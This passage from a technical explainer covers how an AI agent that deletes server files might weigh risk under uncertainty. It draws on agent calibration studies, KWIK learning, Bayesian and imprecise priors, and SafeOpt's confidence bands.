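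*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes absolute constraints that still let an AI system take small risks. The system multiplies the severity of each possible violation by its probability and rounds small totals to zero. Barrington notes that someone could split an act that is certain to kill into n acts, each with a 1/n chance of killing. He suggests allowing less risk to a system that has already taken some. On the server, this would work like the 1% limit for a whole run. The drawback is that two identical deletions can get different labels depending on which comes first.

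### Confidence at each step and over a whole run

An agent built on a large language model can state its confidence at each step, but multiplying these figures can give the wrong probability that the whole run will succeed, even if each figure is perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two steps whose success depends on the same fair coin. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. In both cases, a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, but multiplying gives 25% for the run.

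Lin and colleagues also give a limit on the error. Let p_k be the probability that step k succeeds and q_k the probability that it succeeds if every earlier step did. If any failed step ruins the run, the true probability of success R is the product of all the q_k, and the error from multiplying the p_k instead satisfies

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

where T is the number of steps. In the coin example, p₂ is 0.5 and q₂ is either 1 or 0, so the limit is 0.5, while the actual error is 0.25. The limit is of little use for long runs. In a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once the correlation between each step's success and a clean record up to that point reaches about 0.13. Methods that guarantee an error rate of α at each step, such as conformal prediction, have a similar problem, because without information about how errors are related the guaranteed risk grows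 to Tα.

Lin and colleagues therefore evaluate forecasts for the whole run. At each checkpoint, the agent states the probability that it will complete its task. To calculate their metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, they group forecasts of similar confidence, measure the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. A perfect score is zero. Forecasts that are too low early in a run can cancel out forecasts that are too high later, so they also report whether the average forecast at each step was too high or too low.

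They gave agents up to six steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, and up to 50 on ALFWorld, a simulated household. For comparison, they fitted a baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps taken. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a forecast from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step count | Ranking score, stated confidence | Ranking score, step count |
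|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, neither difference between stated confidence and the step count was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better on both measures. Llama's ranking score was well below 0.5, so its higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed. The step count did well partly because successful ALFWorld runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. It would be much less informative for an agent with a fixed list of folders to delete.

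On the HotpotQA questions, however, the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger commercial model, ranked runs better than the step count did, but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. Whether stated confidence is informative therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. All the long runs came from two small models in one simulated environment, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

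Agents were overconfident late in their runs with every combination of model and task. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's were too high throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end.

The researchers also used ALFWorld to measure the error from multiplying success rates. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them would be correct, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, multiplication gave 14%, and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplication was too pessimistic because errors tended to occur in the same runs. It would be too optimistic for the 250 folders, because exactly one of them matters and a loss is therefore certain.

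ALFWorld agents usually made their first mistake early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both models' average stated confidence in the mistaken action was about 85%. The agent later got back to where it had been in around six in ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten succeeded, because undoing the mistake had used up too many steps.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure alone doesn't determine when to intervene. They recommend comparing the expected results of intervening and continuing. That comparison can differ between two moments with the same risk. For example, asking finance just before the server agent empties the recycle bin can save the file, while asking a minute later takes just as much staff time but is too late to save it.

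## Counting observations and eliminating hypotheses

To apply the cost rule, the agent has to know whether the probability of a destructive deletion is below 0.4%. It can get evidence from its log by counting how often past deletions went wrong, or by ruling out hypotheses about which files people need and checking whether the remaining ones make the same prediction about the next file.

### What a clean record shows

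Suppose every deletion has the same probability r of being destructive, independently of the others. The chance of n harmless deletions in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. A long clean record would be unlikely if r were large, so the agent can rule out every r that gives its record a chance below 5%. The largest remaining r is the upper bound, and it satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. For 200 clean deletions, it is 1.5%, nearly four times the threshold. The agent needs 748 clean deletions to bring the bound below 0.4%.

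The 5% is how often the method fails across many logs, not the probability that it failed for this one. If the true rate were 1.5%, about one agent in twenty would still have a clean log after 200 deletions.

| What the agent might destroy | Threshold | Clean deletions needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday photograph | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| An ordinary needed file | 0.4% | 748 | 1,149 |
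| An ordinary needed file, with a 1% limit on the risk of any loss in 250 deletions | 0.004% | about 75,000 | about 115,000 |
| The accounts | 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |

Past failures raise these numbers. With one destructive deletion in the log, the agent needs about 1,200 deletions instead of 748.

Gathering the evidence by trial and error is risky. If the true rate is exactly 0.4%, 748 deletions destroy three files on average. The average is about three at every small threshold, because the number of trials needed rises as the threshold falls. That loss might be acceptable for holiday photographs but not for sets of accounts.

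The log may also contain less evidence than its length suggests. A deletion counts as harmless only if nobody needs the file within a year, so last month's deletions provide little evidence so far. If half of the 200 are less than a year old, n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If all 200 relied on the same backup, they are closer to one observation than to 200. For the new directory, n is zero, so the agent has no bound.

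The 3/n rule only works for a record with no failures. To estimate a probability that could be anything, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, use the Hoeffding bound, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The frequency is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this gives 738 observations, which is close to 748 only by coincidence. An estimate that may be off by five percentage points cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 4%, and getting within 0.4 points takes about 115,000 observations. The Hoeffding bound requires so many because it has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where frequencies vary the most. Increasing precision also takes many more observations than increasing confidence, since halving ε quadruples the count, while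 cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles it.

An agent that doubts whether all directories have the same failure rate can keep a separate count for each. Suppose it has 40 directories and wants 95% confidence that every estimate is within five percentage points of the true rate. By the union bound, it can allow each estimate a 0.125% chance of being further off than that. It then needs 1,476 observations per directory, or about 59,000 in total. Pooling all the directories would take only 738 observations, but the pooled failure rate can be low even when one directory is dangerous.

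### Known and unknown situations in E³ and R-max

Two well-known algorithms published in 2002, E³ by Kearns and Singh and R-max by Brafman and Tennenholtz, use counts of this kind in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Both treat the world as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It treats each combination of state and action as unknown until the count is high enough for a bound such as Hoeffding's to guarantee accurate estimates of those probabilities, and then labels it known.

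The two algorithms use the label slightly differently. E³, short for "explicit explore or exploit", first plans within the known part of the world. If it can get nearly the best possible reward there, it follows that plan, and otherwise it explores the unknown part. R-max makes a single plan that assumes every unknown combination gives the highest possible reward, so the agent favors whatever it has tried least. Either the reward is high, or the agent gathers the observations it needs to label the combination known. Li and colleagues note that this guarantees a polynomial limit on the number of steps at which R-max behaves much worse than the best policy, which means the limit grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem rather than exponentially.

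That works well in a game that restarts after each loss. On the server, R-max would go straight to the finance directory, because it had never deleted anything there, and keep deleting until it had a good estimate of how often deleting there caused a disaster.

A cautious agent can use the same labels in the opposite way and plan as though every unknown action had the worst possible result. MOReL, the planning method that supplied the known-odds definition, does something similar: it treats unknown situations as the end of the run, with a heavy penalty. But if caution keeps the agent from ever acting in the finance directory, its count there never rises and the directory stays unknown. The agent needs a way to learn about an action without taking it, such as asking somebody.

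### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li and colleagues generalized the known/unknown labels in these algorithms into a requirement for any learner, which they called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A run goes as follows.

1. The environment picks a true rule from the learner's hypothesis class. The learner knows the class but not the rule.
2. In each round, the environment presents an input, such as a file. The order can be as unhelpful as possible.
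3. The learner either predicts the output, such as "needed" or "unneeded", or answers "don't know".
4. After a "don't know", the learner observes the true output, possibly with some noise. After a prediction, it gets no such feedback.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction the learner makes during a run must be within ε of the truth. The number of "don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed limit, ideally one that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

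Allowing unhelpful inputs is reasonable because an agent's own actions change what it sees next. Once the server agent has cleared out the temporary folders, most of the files left are of other kinds. A guarantee that assumes future files are drawn at random from the same mixture as past ones would then no longer apply.

The simplest KWIK learner, which memorizes, answers "don't know" the first time it meets each input and repeats the observed output afterwards. On the server, it would ask about every file once. The enumeration algorithm does better by keeping a list of all hypotheses in the hypothesis class that fit the outputs observed so far. If they all make the same prediction about a new input, the algorithm makes that prediction. If they differ, it answers "don't know", sees the true output and removes every hypothesis that was wrong.

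For example, an agent might consider the two earlier hypotheses, that old files are unneeded and that files in temporary folders are unneeded, along with two that combine them.

| A file is unneeded if | Old file, temporary folder | Old file, ordinary folder | New file, temporary folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is old | unneeded | unneeded | needed |
| it is in a temporary folder | unneeded | needed | unneeded |
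| both are true | unneeded | needed | needed |
| either is true | unneeded | unneeded | unneeded |

All four hypotheses fit the 200 deletions in the log, so the agent can't eliminate any of them from the log, even though counting those deletions lowered the bound on the failure rate to 1.5%. The hypotheses make different predictions about the spreadsheets, so the agent asks the finance staff whether they need them. If they do, the first and last hypotheses are eliminated. The next file is new and in a temporary folder, and the two remaining hypotheses make different predictions about it, so the agent asks again. If somebody needs that file too, only "both are true" is left.

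Each "don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so an agent with |H| hypotheses never needs to say it more than |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage over memorizing with a bar and its regular customers. One customer, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 customers there are about a million possible groups, and memorizing could require a "don't know" for each. But there are only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 379.

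### Working out what has not been observed

A learner can't list every hypothesis in an infinite class, but it may still be able to work out where the remaining hypotheses agree. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent crosses a network of edges. Each edge has three known numbers, such as [1,0,0], and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The three weights are the same for every edge, but the agent doesn't know them. It has crossed an edge [1,1,1] that cost 3 and an edge [1,0,0] that cost 1.

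An agent that has observed a cost of 3 for [1,1,1] and 1 for [1,0,0] can infer the cost of [0,1,1], an edge it has never crossed. Since [0,1,1] is [1,1,1] minus [1,0,0], its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the individual values of the second and third weights. The agent cannot infer the cost of [0,0,1], because it knows only that the first weight is 1 and that the other two add up to 2. The third weight alone could be anything.

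An ordinary learner would pick one set of weights that fits, such as 1, 1 and 1. These weights give a cost of 2 for [0,1,1], which is right, and a cost of 1 for [0,0,1], which is a guess, but the learner's output doesn't distinguish the two. The true weights in the example are 1, 2 and 0, so the unknown edge has a cost of 0. An agent that trusted the guess would stay on a known route and never find the lower-cost one. A KWIK learner answers "don't know" for [0,0,1], observes that the cost is 0, and can then solve for all three weights. With d weights and no noise, it never needs more than d "don't know" answers.

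The learner can make reliable predictions before it identifies the true rule. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to predict the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point. After two observations, the hidden point could usually be in either of two places, one on each side of the line through the observed points. Any point on that line is equally far from both places, so the learner can predict its distance to the hidden point with certainty. Similarly, the server agent doesn't need to know why a file is unneeded if every remaining explanation implies that it is.

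Noise makes elimination much slower, because one surprising observation no longer proves a hypothesis wrong. For the weighted sum, the limit rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴. Li and colleagues also show how to choose between two predictors of a probability when one of them is accurate. Whenever the two differ by more than ε, the learner answers "don't know" and adds to each predictor's running total of squared errors. After enough disagreements, it can discard the predictor with the larger total. With ε and δ at 0.05, their formula gives about 13,100 disagreements, whereas one would be enough without noise. An agent that learns only from whether people later came looking for files has this kind of noisy evidence, and it would learn much faster from a clerk who knows the answer.

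### The price of never being wrong

For some classes of rules, a learner that is not allowed to be wrong (a KWIK learner) has to answer "don't know" very many times. One such class is conjunctions, which require a certain combination of properties. For example, a file might be unneeded exactly when it is old, duplicated and not in the finance directory. Li and colleagues report that when the combination is chosen from n yes-or-no properties, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) "don't know" answers, whereas a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes. With 40 properties, that is about a million "don't know" answers compared with at most 41 mistakes.

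The guessing learner starts with the strictest rule, which requires every property and its opposite. No file qualifies as unneeded under this rule, so the learner at first predicts "needed" for every file. When it learns that a file was unneeded, it drops all the requirements that file did not meet. With n properties, the first mistake removes n of the 2n requirements, and each later mistake removes at least one more.

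All of these mistakes leave an unneeded file in place. The learner never deletes a needed file, as long as the true rule is a conjunction of these properties. Under KWIK, both errors count as failures, so for this agent the million questions would mostly prevent the less harmful one. But the guessing learner has to find out when it was wrong, and normally nobody mentions an unneeded file that was left alone, so the learner never relaxes its rule.

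The trade is worse when only a mistake can reveal the dangerous case. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, consider a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. A guessing learner predicts "negative" until it is wrong once, and then it knows the rule. A KWIK learner may have to answer "don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) uses the same case to argue that requiring absolute certainty is "excessively strong". But the lottery of 250 folders, one of which holds the only copy of a needed file, has the same structure. The guessing learner's one mistake would lose the file, and avoiding that mistake for certain can take 249 questions.

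Whether that is too many depends on the value of the file. Sayedi and colleagues make it possible to work out how many "don't know" answers a learner avoids by being allowed up to k mistakes. In their basic method for k = 1, when the remaining hypotheses disagree, the learner counts how many are on each side. If the smaller side has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, the learner goes with the majority. Otherwise it answers "don't know". Each "don't know" eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than √|H|, which the learner can sort out by ordinary enumeration. They compare this to a puzzle in which you have two eggs and want to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. You can take big steps with the first egg, but once it breaks you have to go up floor by floor with the second.

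For a class of 10,000 hypotheses, their limits are roughly as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Most "don't know" answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 141 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 13 | 0 |

At 1 unit of staff time per question and 250 units per lost file, the first mistake is worth allowing because it saves up to 9,858 questions, but not the second, which saves only about 76. For the accounts, at 100,000 units, even the first mistake isn't worth allowing. These figures are for the worst case. An agent will ask less often if its files arrive in a more helpful order, and can ask even less often if it chooses which files to ask about. To find an age limit between 1 and 365 days, a KWIK learner may need 364 questions if the files arrive in the wrong order, but nine are enough if it can always ask about a file in the middle of the remaining range.

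Li and colleagues left open whether any single number describes how many "don't know" answers a hypothesis class requires. For learners that always guess, Littlestone's dimension gives the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) extends this measure to learners that can either guess or answer "don't know".

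### If the true rule is not in the class

All of these guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is on the enumeration algorithm's initial list. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses can all make the same wrong prediction, as they did about the clerk's year-end files.

With yes-or-no outputs, the answers to the algorithm's queries can't contradict every hypothesis, so they can't reveal the problem. The algorithm makes a query only when some hypotheses predict "needed" and others "unneeded", so at least one hypothesis survives either answer. The edge-cost learner can't detect the problem either, because it queries only edges that could have any cost. The hidden-point learner might detect it, since three measured distances may fit no single point. A KWIK run also provides no feedback on confident predictions, which is where the errors would show up.

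Li and colleagues require the limit on "don't know" answers to hold even when the true rule is outside the class, though the predictions no longer have to be accurate. The agent therefore asks fewer questions as the run goes on whether or not it has learned anything true, so an operator can't infer competence from the drop.

The designers can enlarge the class, but the agent may then have to ask more questions. For example, they could cover the year-end files by adding the possibility that people need a file again in a particular month. Combining each of the four earlier hypotheses with one of the twelve months, or with no special month, gives 52 hypotheses and raises the limit from 3 questions to 51. If each of 40 directories may follow its own rule, the limit is 2,040. That number is manageable only because the designers guessed that the month might matter. Taylor and colleagues noted in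 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as short lists of hypotheses or weighted sums of a few quantities. Neural networks are far too complex to belong to such classes.

Another option is to accept that the hypothesis class is slightly wrong. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allow the best hypothesis to have some error and still obtain efficient reinforcement learning from an efficient learner that tolerates this error. However, learning can be much slower even in simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of weights in a weighted sum.

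If every edge cost can differ from the weighted sum by up to 0.1, the cost of [0,1,1] is no longer exactly 2. It could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3, because the two observations and the new edge may each be off by 0.1. Predictions that combine more observations accumulate more error, so the agent has to ask about edges whose costs it could otherwise have worked out. A small allowance for error also doesn't help with the year-end files. A hypothesis that gives them a 1% chance of being needed, when finance will certainly need them, is off by 99 percentage points, and an allowance that large would permit almost any prediction.

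Later research mostly drops the ban on mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a "don't know" a finite one. It drops the realizability assumption and limits regret, the difference between the learner's total penalty and that of the best rule in its class. This guarantee holds even when no rule in the class is perfect, but it is weaker. If the best available rule would destroy ten needed files, a learner with zero regret could also destroy ten.

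*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies ordinary inputs from a fixed but unknown distribution, mixed with inputs that an adversary has inserted. Declining to answer counts as an error only for the ordinary ones. Over T rounds, its algorithms make on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) needless abstentions, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is a setting between 0 and 1 and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is. For 10,000 files and d = 1, ignoring constants as well, α = 0.1 gives about 16 mistakes and 4,000 needless abstentions, and α = 0.25 gives about 1,000 of each.

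The same work proves that no learner can avoid the trade-off. Against some adversaries, a learner makes at least on the order of T^α mistakes or at least on the order of T^(1−α) needless abstentions. A learner that makes almost no mistakes may therefore have to decline a fixed share of ordinary inputs however long it runs. The results extend to learners that see the true output only after making a prediction, the reverse of KWIK. The server agent is in that position if it leaves doubtful folders alone without asking anyone. Under other assumptions, an agent that asks can do better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm that questions a mentor at a rate that falls to zero, provided that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

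## Probability distributions, confidence bands and sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in, whereas the enumeration algorithm only keeps or discards hypotheses. The Bayesian agent can therefore learn from noisy evidence, and it always has an estimate to compare with the 0.4% threshold. But the estimate depends partly on what the agent assumed before it had any evidence, and when the harm is rare, that assumption can determine the label.

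### From a prior to a prediction

The probabilities an agent starts with are its prior, and the ones it holds after seeing the evidence are its posterior. Suppose the server agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, that 0.1% of deletions are destructive and that 2% are. Its predicted risk for the next deletion is the average, 1.05%. It then looks at its log, which shows 200 deletions, all harmless. The chance of this record is 82% under the first hypothesis and 1.8% under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of the record under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of the second hypothesis falls from 50% to 2.1%, and the predicted risk falls to 0.14%.

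For neural networks, Gillis and Trappenberg write the same calculation as an integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here D is the data, w is one possible setting of the network's weights, and y is the outcome for input x. Researchers can compute the posterior p(w | D) exactly only for the simplest networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that need little computation often differ substantially from it.

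If the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, the agent needs a prior over the whole range. A common choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose predicted risk is a/(a + b). The agent adds 1 to a after each destructive deletion and 1 to b after each harmless one. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely.

### What a single probability hides

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both give a predicted risk of 50%. An agent with the first belief has no idea what the rate is, while an agent with the second is about 95% sure that it lies between 47% and 53%. The entropy of the prediction is one bit in both cases. To find how much of it comes from ignorance, the agent works out the entropy it would face if it knew the rate, averages this over its beliefs about the rate, and subtracts the result from the total:

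ignorance = H(average p) − average H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a group of neural networks, each of which supplies one value of p.

| Belief about the failure rate | Predicted risk | Total entropy (bits) | From chance | From ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
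| Either 0% or 100%, equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Beta(500, 500) | 50% | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| Beta(1, 201), the uniform prior after 200 harmless deletions | 0.50% | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.003 |

The last row shows why this measure can mislead an agent about rare harms. Only 0.003 bits come from ignorance, because the total entropy is small. But the agent gives a 45% probability to the rate being above the 0.4% threshold, so it doesn't know which side of the threshold the rate is on. An agent that asks only when ignorance exceeds 0.01 bits would not ask here.

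### How the prior can decide the label

The uniform prior is one standard choice for an agent without information, but many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½). The rule that produces it gives equivalent priors whether you describe the risk as a rate, such as 1 in 200, or as odds, such as 1 to 199.

After 200 harmless deletions, two agents with the same log can both calculate correctly and still act differently because they have different priors. With the uniform prior, the predicted risk is 1/202, or 0.50%, which is above the 0.4% threshold. By the cost rule, this agent expects to lose 1.24 units if it deletes and 1 if it asks, so it asks. With the Jeffreys prior, the predicted risk is 0.5/201, or 0.25%, which is below the threshold. This agent expects to lose only 0.62 units if it deletes, so it deletes.

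Enough data outweighs the prior once the log contains some failures. With 10 destructive deletions in 2,000, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.55% and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.52%. If the log stays clean, both estimates keep falling, but the uniform prior's remains about twice the Jeffreys prior's, so there is always some threshold between them. To get below the 0.001% threshold for the accounts, an agent needs about 100,000 harmless deletions with the uniform prior and about 50,000 with the Jeffreys prior.

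Designers can base the agent's prior on what people already know, such as an administrator's records from 50 similar servers. This helps with ordinary folders, but for a folder unlike any in those records, the administrator would also be guessing.

### Sets of distributions and the worst-case rule

An agent can use a set of priors instead of choosing one. In the statistician Peter Walley's imprecise beta model, the set contains every beta prior whose two parameters sum to a fixed number s. After k destructive deletions out of n, the predicted risk that the next deletion is destructive ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2 and 200 harmless deletions, the range is 0 to 0.99%.

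The width of the range reflects the amount of evidence. In the new directory, where the agent has no record, the range is 0 to 100%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give 50% there, the same estimate an agent would give for a fair coin it had tested thousands of times.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for choosing an action given a set of distributions. The agent finds each action's worst expected result over the set and takes the action for which that result is best. The worst expected loss from deleting is 250 × 0.99%, or about 2.5 units, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent asks. They derived the rule from conditions on preferences. The distinctive condition is that someone indifferent between two gambles should like a mixture of them at least as much, because mixing can protect against not knowing the odds.

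The methods differ in how long a clean record they require before the agent may delete an ordinary file without asking.

| Method | Risk after 200 harmless deletions | Label at a 0.4% threshold | Harmless deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.25% | certain | 125 |
| Uniform prior | 0.50% | uncertain | 249 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2, upper end | 0.99% | uncertain | 499 |
| 95% upper bound from counting | 1.5% | uncertain | 748 |

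The best-known argument for treating unknown odds differently from known ones is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball. Many people would rather win $100 if it is red than if it is black, but would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

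The worst-case rule fits both choices. A bet on black may have no chance of winning, because the urn might contain no black balls, while a bet on red always has a one-in-three chance. A bet on "red or yellow" has only a one-in-three chance if there are no yellow balls, while "black or yellow" has a two-in-three chance whatever the mixture.

A critic could say that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Ellsberg answered that some people, including some who knew the theory well, kept to their choices after thinking about the conflict. This is only modest support, since people can also persist in mistakes. A stronger, practical argument for the server agent is that its designers may not trust any single prior enough to make the accounts' survival depend on it.

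### When evidence widens the set

An agent that uses a set of distributions can become less sure after seeing new evidence, whatever that evidence is. This is called dilation.

Suppose an administrator tossed a fair coin for each folder and backed up the folder if the coin landed heads, so the probability that a given folder has a copy is exactly 50%. The agent has no idea whether anyone uses the folder, so the probability of use, q, could be anything from 0 to 100%. A dashboard light is green if the folder is both backed up and in use, or neither, and red otherwise.

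If the light is green, the probability of a copy becomes

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

If the light is red, the probability becomes 1 − q. Since q could be anything, the probability of a copy now ranges from 0 to 100% whichever color the light is. An agent that follows the worst-case rule might have accepted an action when the probability was 50%, but it will refuse that action after seeing either color. According to the beliefs it holds before looking, the agent would do better not to look.

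Defenders of sets of distributions reply that the wide range is accurate, because the light connects something the agent knows to something it knows nothing about. That describes the evidence fairly, but an agent that avoids free information is badly suited to finding out whether a deletion is safe. One remedy is for the agent to decide how it will respond to each color before it looks. A plan to ignore the light then keeps its 50% chance.

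The worst-case rule can also make the agent far too cautious. If the set included every beta prior, with no limit on s, the agent would never learn, because however much evidence it gathered, some priors in the set would be too strong for that evidence to shift. Designers therefore have to limit s, and the label can depend on that limit just as it did on the prior. After 300 harmless deletions, the upper end of the range is 0.33% with s = 1 and 0.66% with s = 2.

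Simplifying a set of distributions can make an agent more cautious. Wang and colleagues describe a simplification that keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each outcome and allows any distribution within those limits. Suppose a deletion may do no harm, lose a file that staff can rebuild for 20 units, or lose a file worth 250 units. One distribution gives these outcomes probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, for an expected loss of 2.7 units. Another gives them 96%, 4% and 0%, for an expected loss of 0.8 units. The limits also allow 96%, 3% and 1%, which raises the worst-case expected loss to 3.1 units, higher than under either original distribution or any mixture of the two.

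### Confidence bands and SafeOpt

The beta models assume that all deletions in a group share one failure rate. Sometimes actions are only similar, but the agent can still use the results of one to predict the results of another. Suppose the server agent automatically deletes files that reach an age limit it chooses. A lower limit frees more space. The company requires at least 99.6% of deletions to be harmless, and the agent has measured 99.9% at a limit of 400 days. This measurement is good evidence about a limit of 399 days and weaker evidence about a limit of 300 days.

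A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, such as the function that maps each age limit to the share of harmless deletions. Designers choose a kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values at two inputs tend to be. After some measurements, the model gives each input x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measured inputs and larger far from them. The confidence band runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where the number β sets its width.

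SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a band of this kind to look for the best input while trying only safe ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as follows.

1. Designers supply at least one input that they know to be safe, a safety threshold h, and a limit L on how fast the function can change, called a Lipschitz constant.
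2. The agent computes the band from its measurements so far.
3. It adds an input x′ to its safe set if, for some x already in the set, the lower end of the band at x minus L times the distance from x to x′ is at least h.
4. Within the safe set, it finds the inputs that could be the best and those whose measurement could enlarge the set.
5. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, then returns to step 2.

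Unlike R-max, SafeOpt explores only where the lower bound is above the threshold. It still learns about new inputs because each safe trial can extend the safe set a little, but it cannot cross an unsafe region to reach a better input on the other side. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a small drone's controller, and Fiedler and colleagues mention uses in robotics and deep brain stimulation.

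### The constant that nobody knows

SafeOpt is safe only if the true function stays inside the confidence band. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a high-probability guarantee that holds even if an adversary chose the function, provided its reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm is below a known limit. This norm roughly measures how large and wiggly a function is relative to the chosen kernel.

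The band depends directly on this number. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) states that, without measurement noise, the error at x is at most P(x) times the norm, where P(x) depends only on the kernel and on where the agent has measured. If designers assume half the true norm, this bound is half as wide as it should be. With noisy measurements, the proofs set β to the norm plus a term for the noise and the required confidence.

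Measurements alone can't determine the norm, because a function can change gently at every measured point and still spike between two of them. Wenzel and colleagues note that finite data generally give only an underestimate of it. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it.

In practice, people had avoided the problem by dropping the guarantee. Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the proven β with a fixed number, such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested fixed values on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the proven β is more than 10. With β = 2, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average, but the figure varied greatly between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the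 band, so the test included a lot of extrapolation.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. A run counts as a violation if the agent tried at least one unsafe input. Final performance is how far the agent got from the safety threshold to the best possible value. The last row shows their own alternative, LoSBO.

| Method | Runs that could not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
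|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set at 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set at 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set at 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

These runs were designed to keep the chance of a violation at or below 1% for each function. With the norm set at 2.5, the violation rate averaged 0.86% across functions, but for the worst function it was more than 13 times the 1% limit. The rate for each function matters because someone tuning a real machine has only one function.

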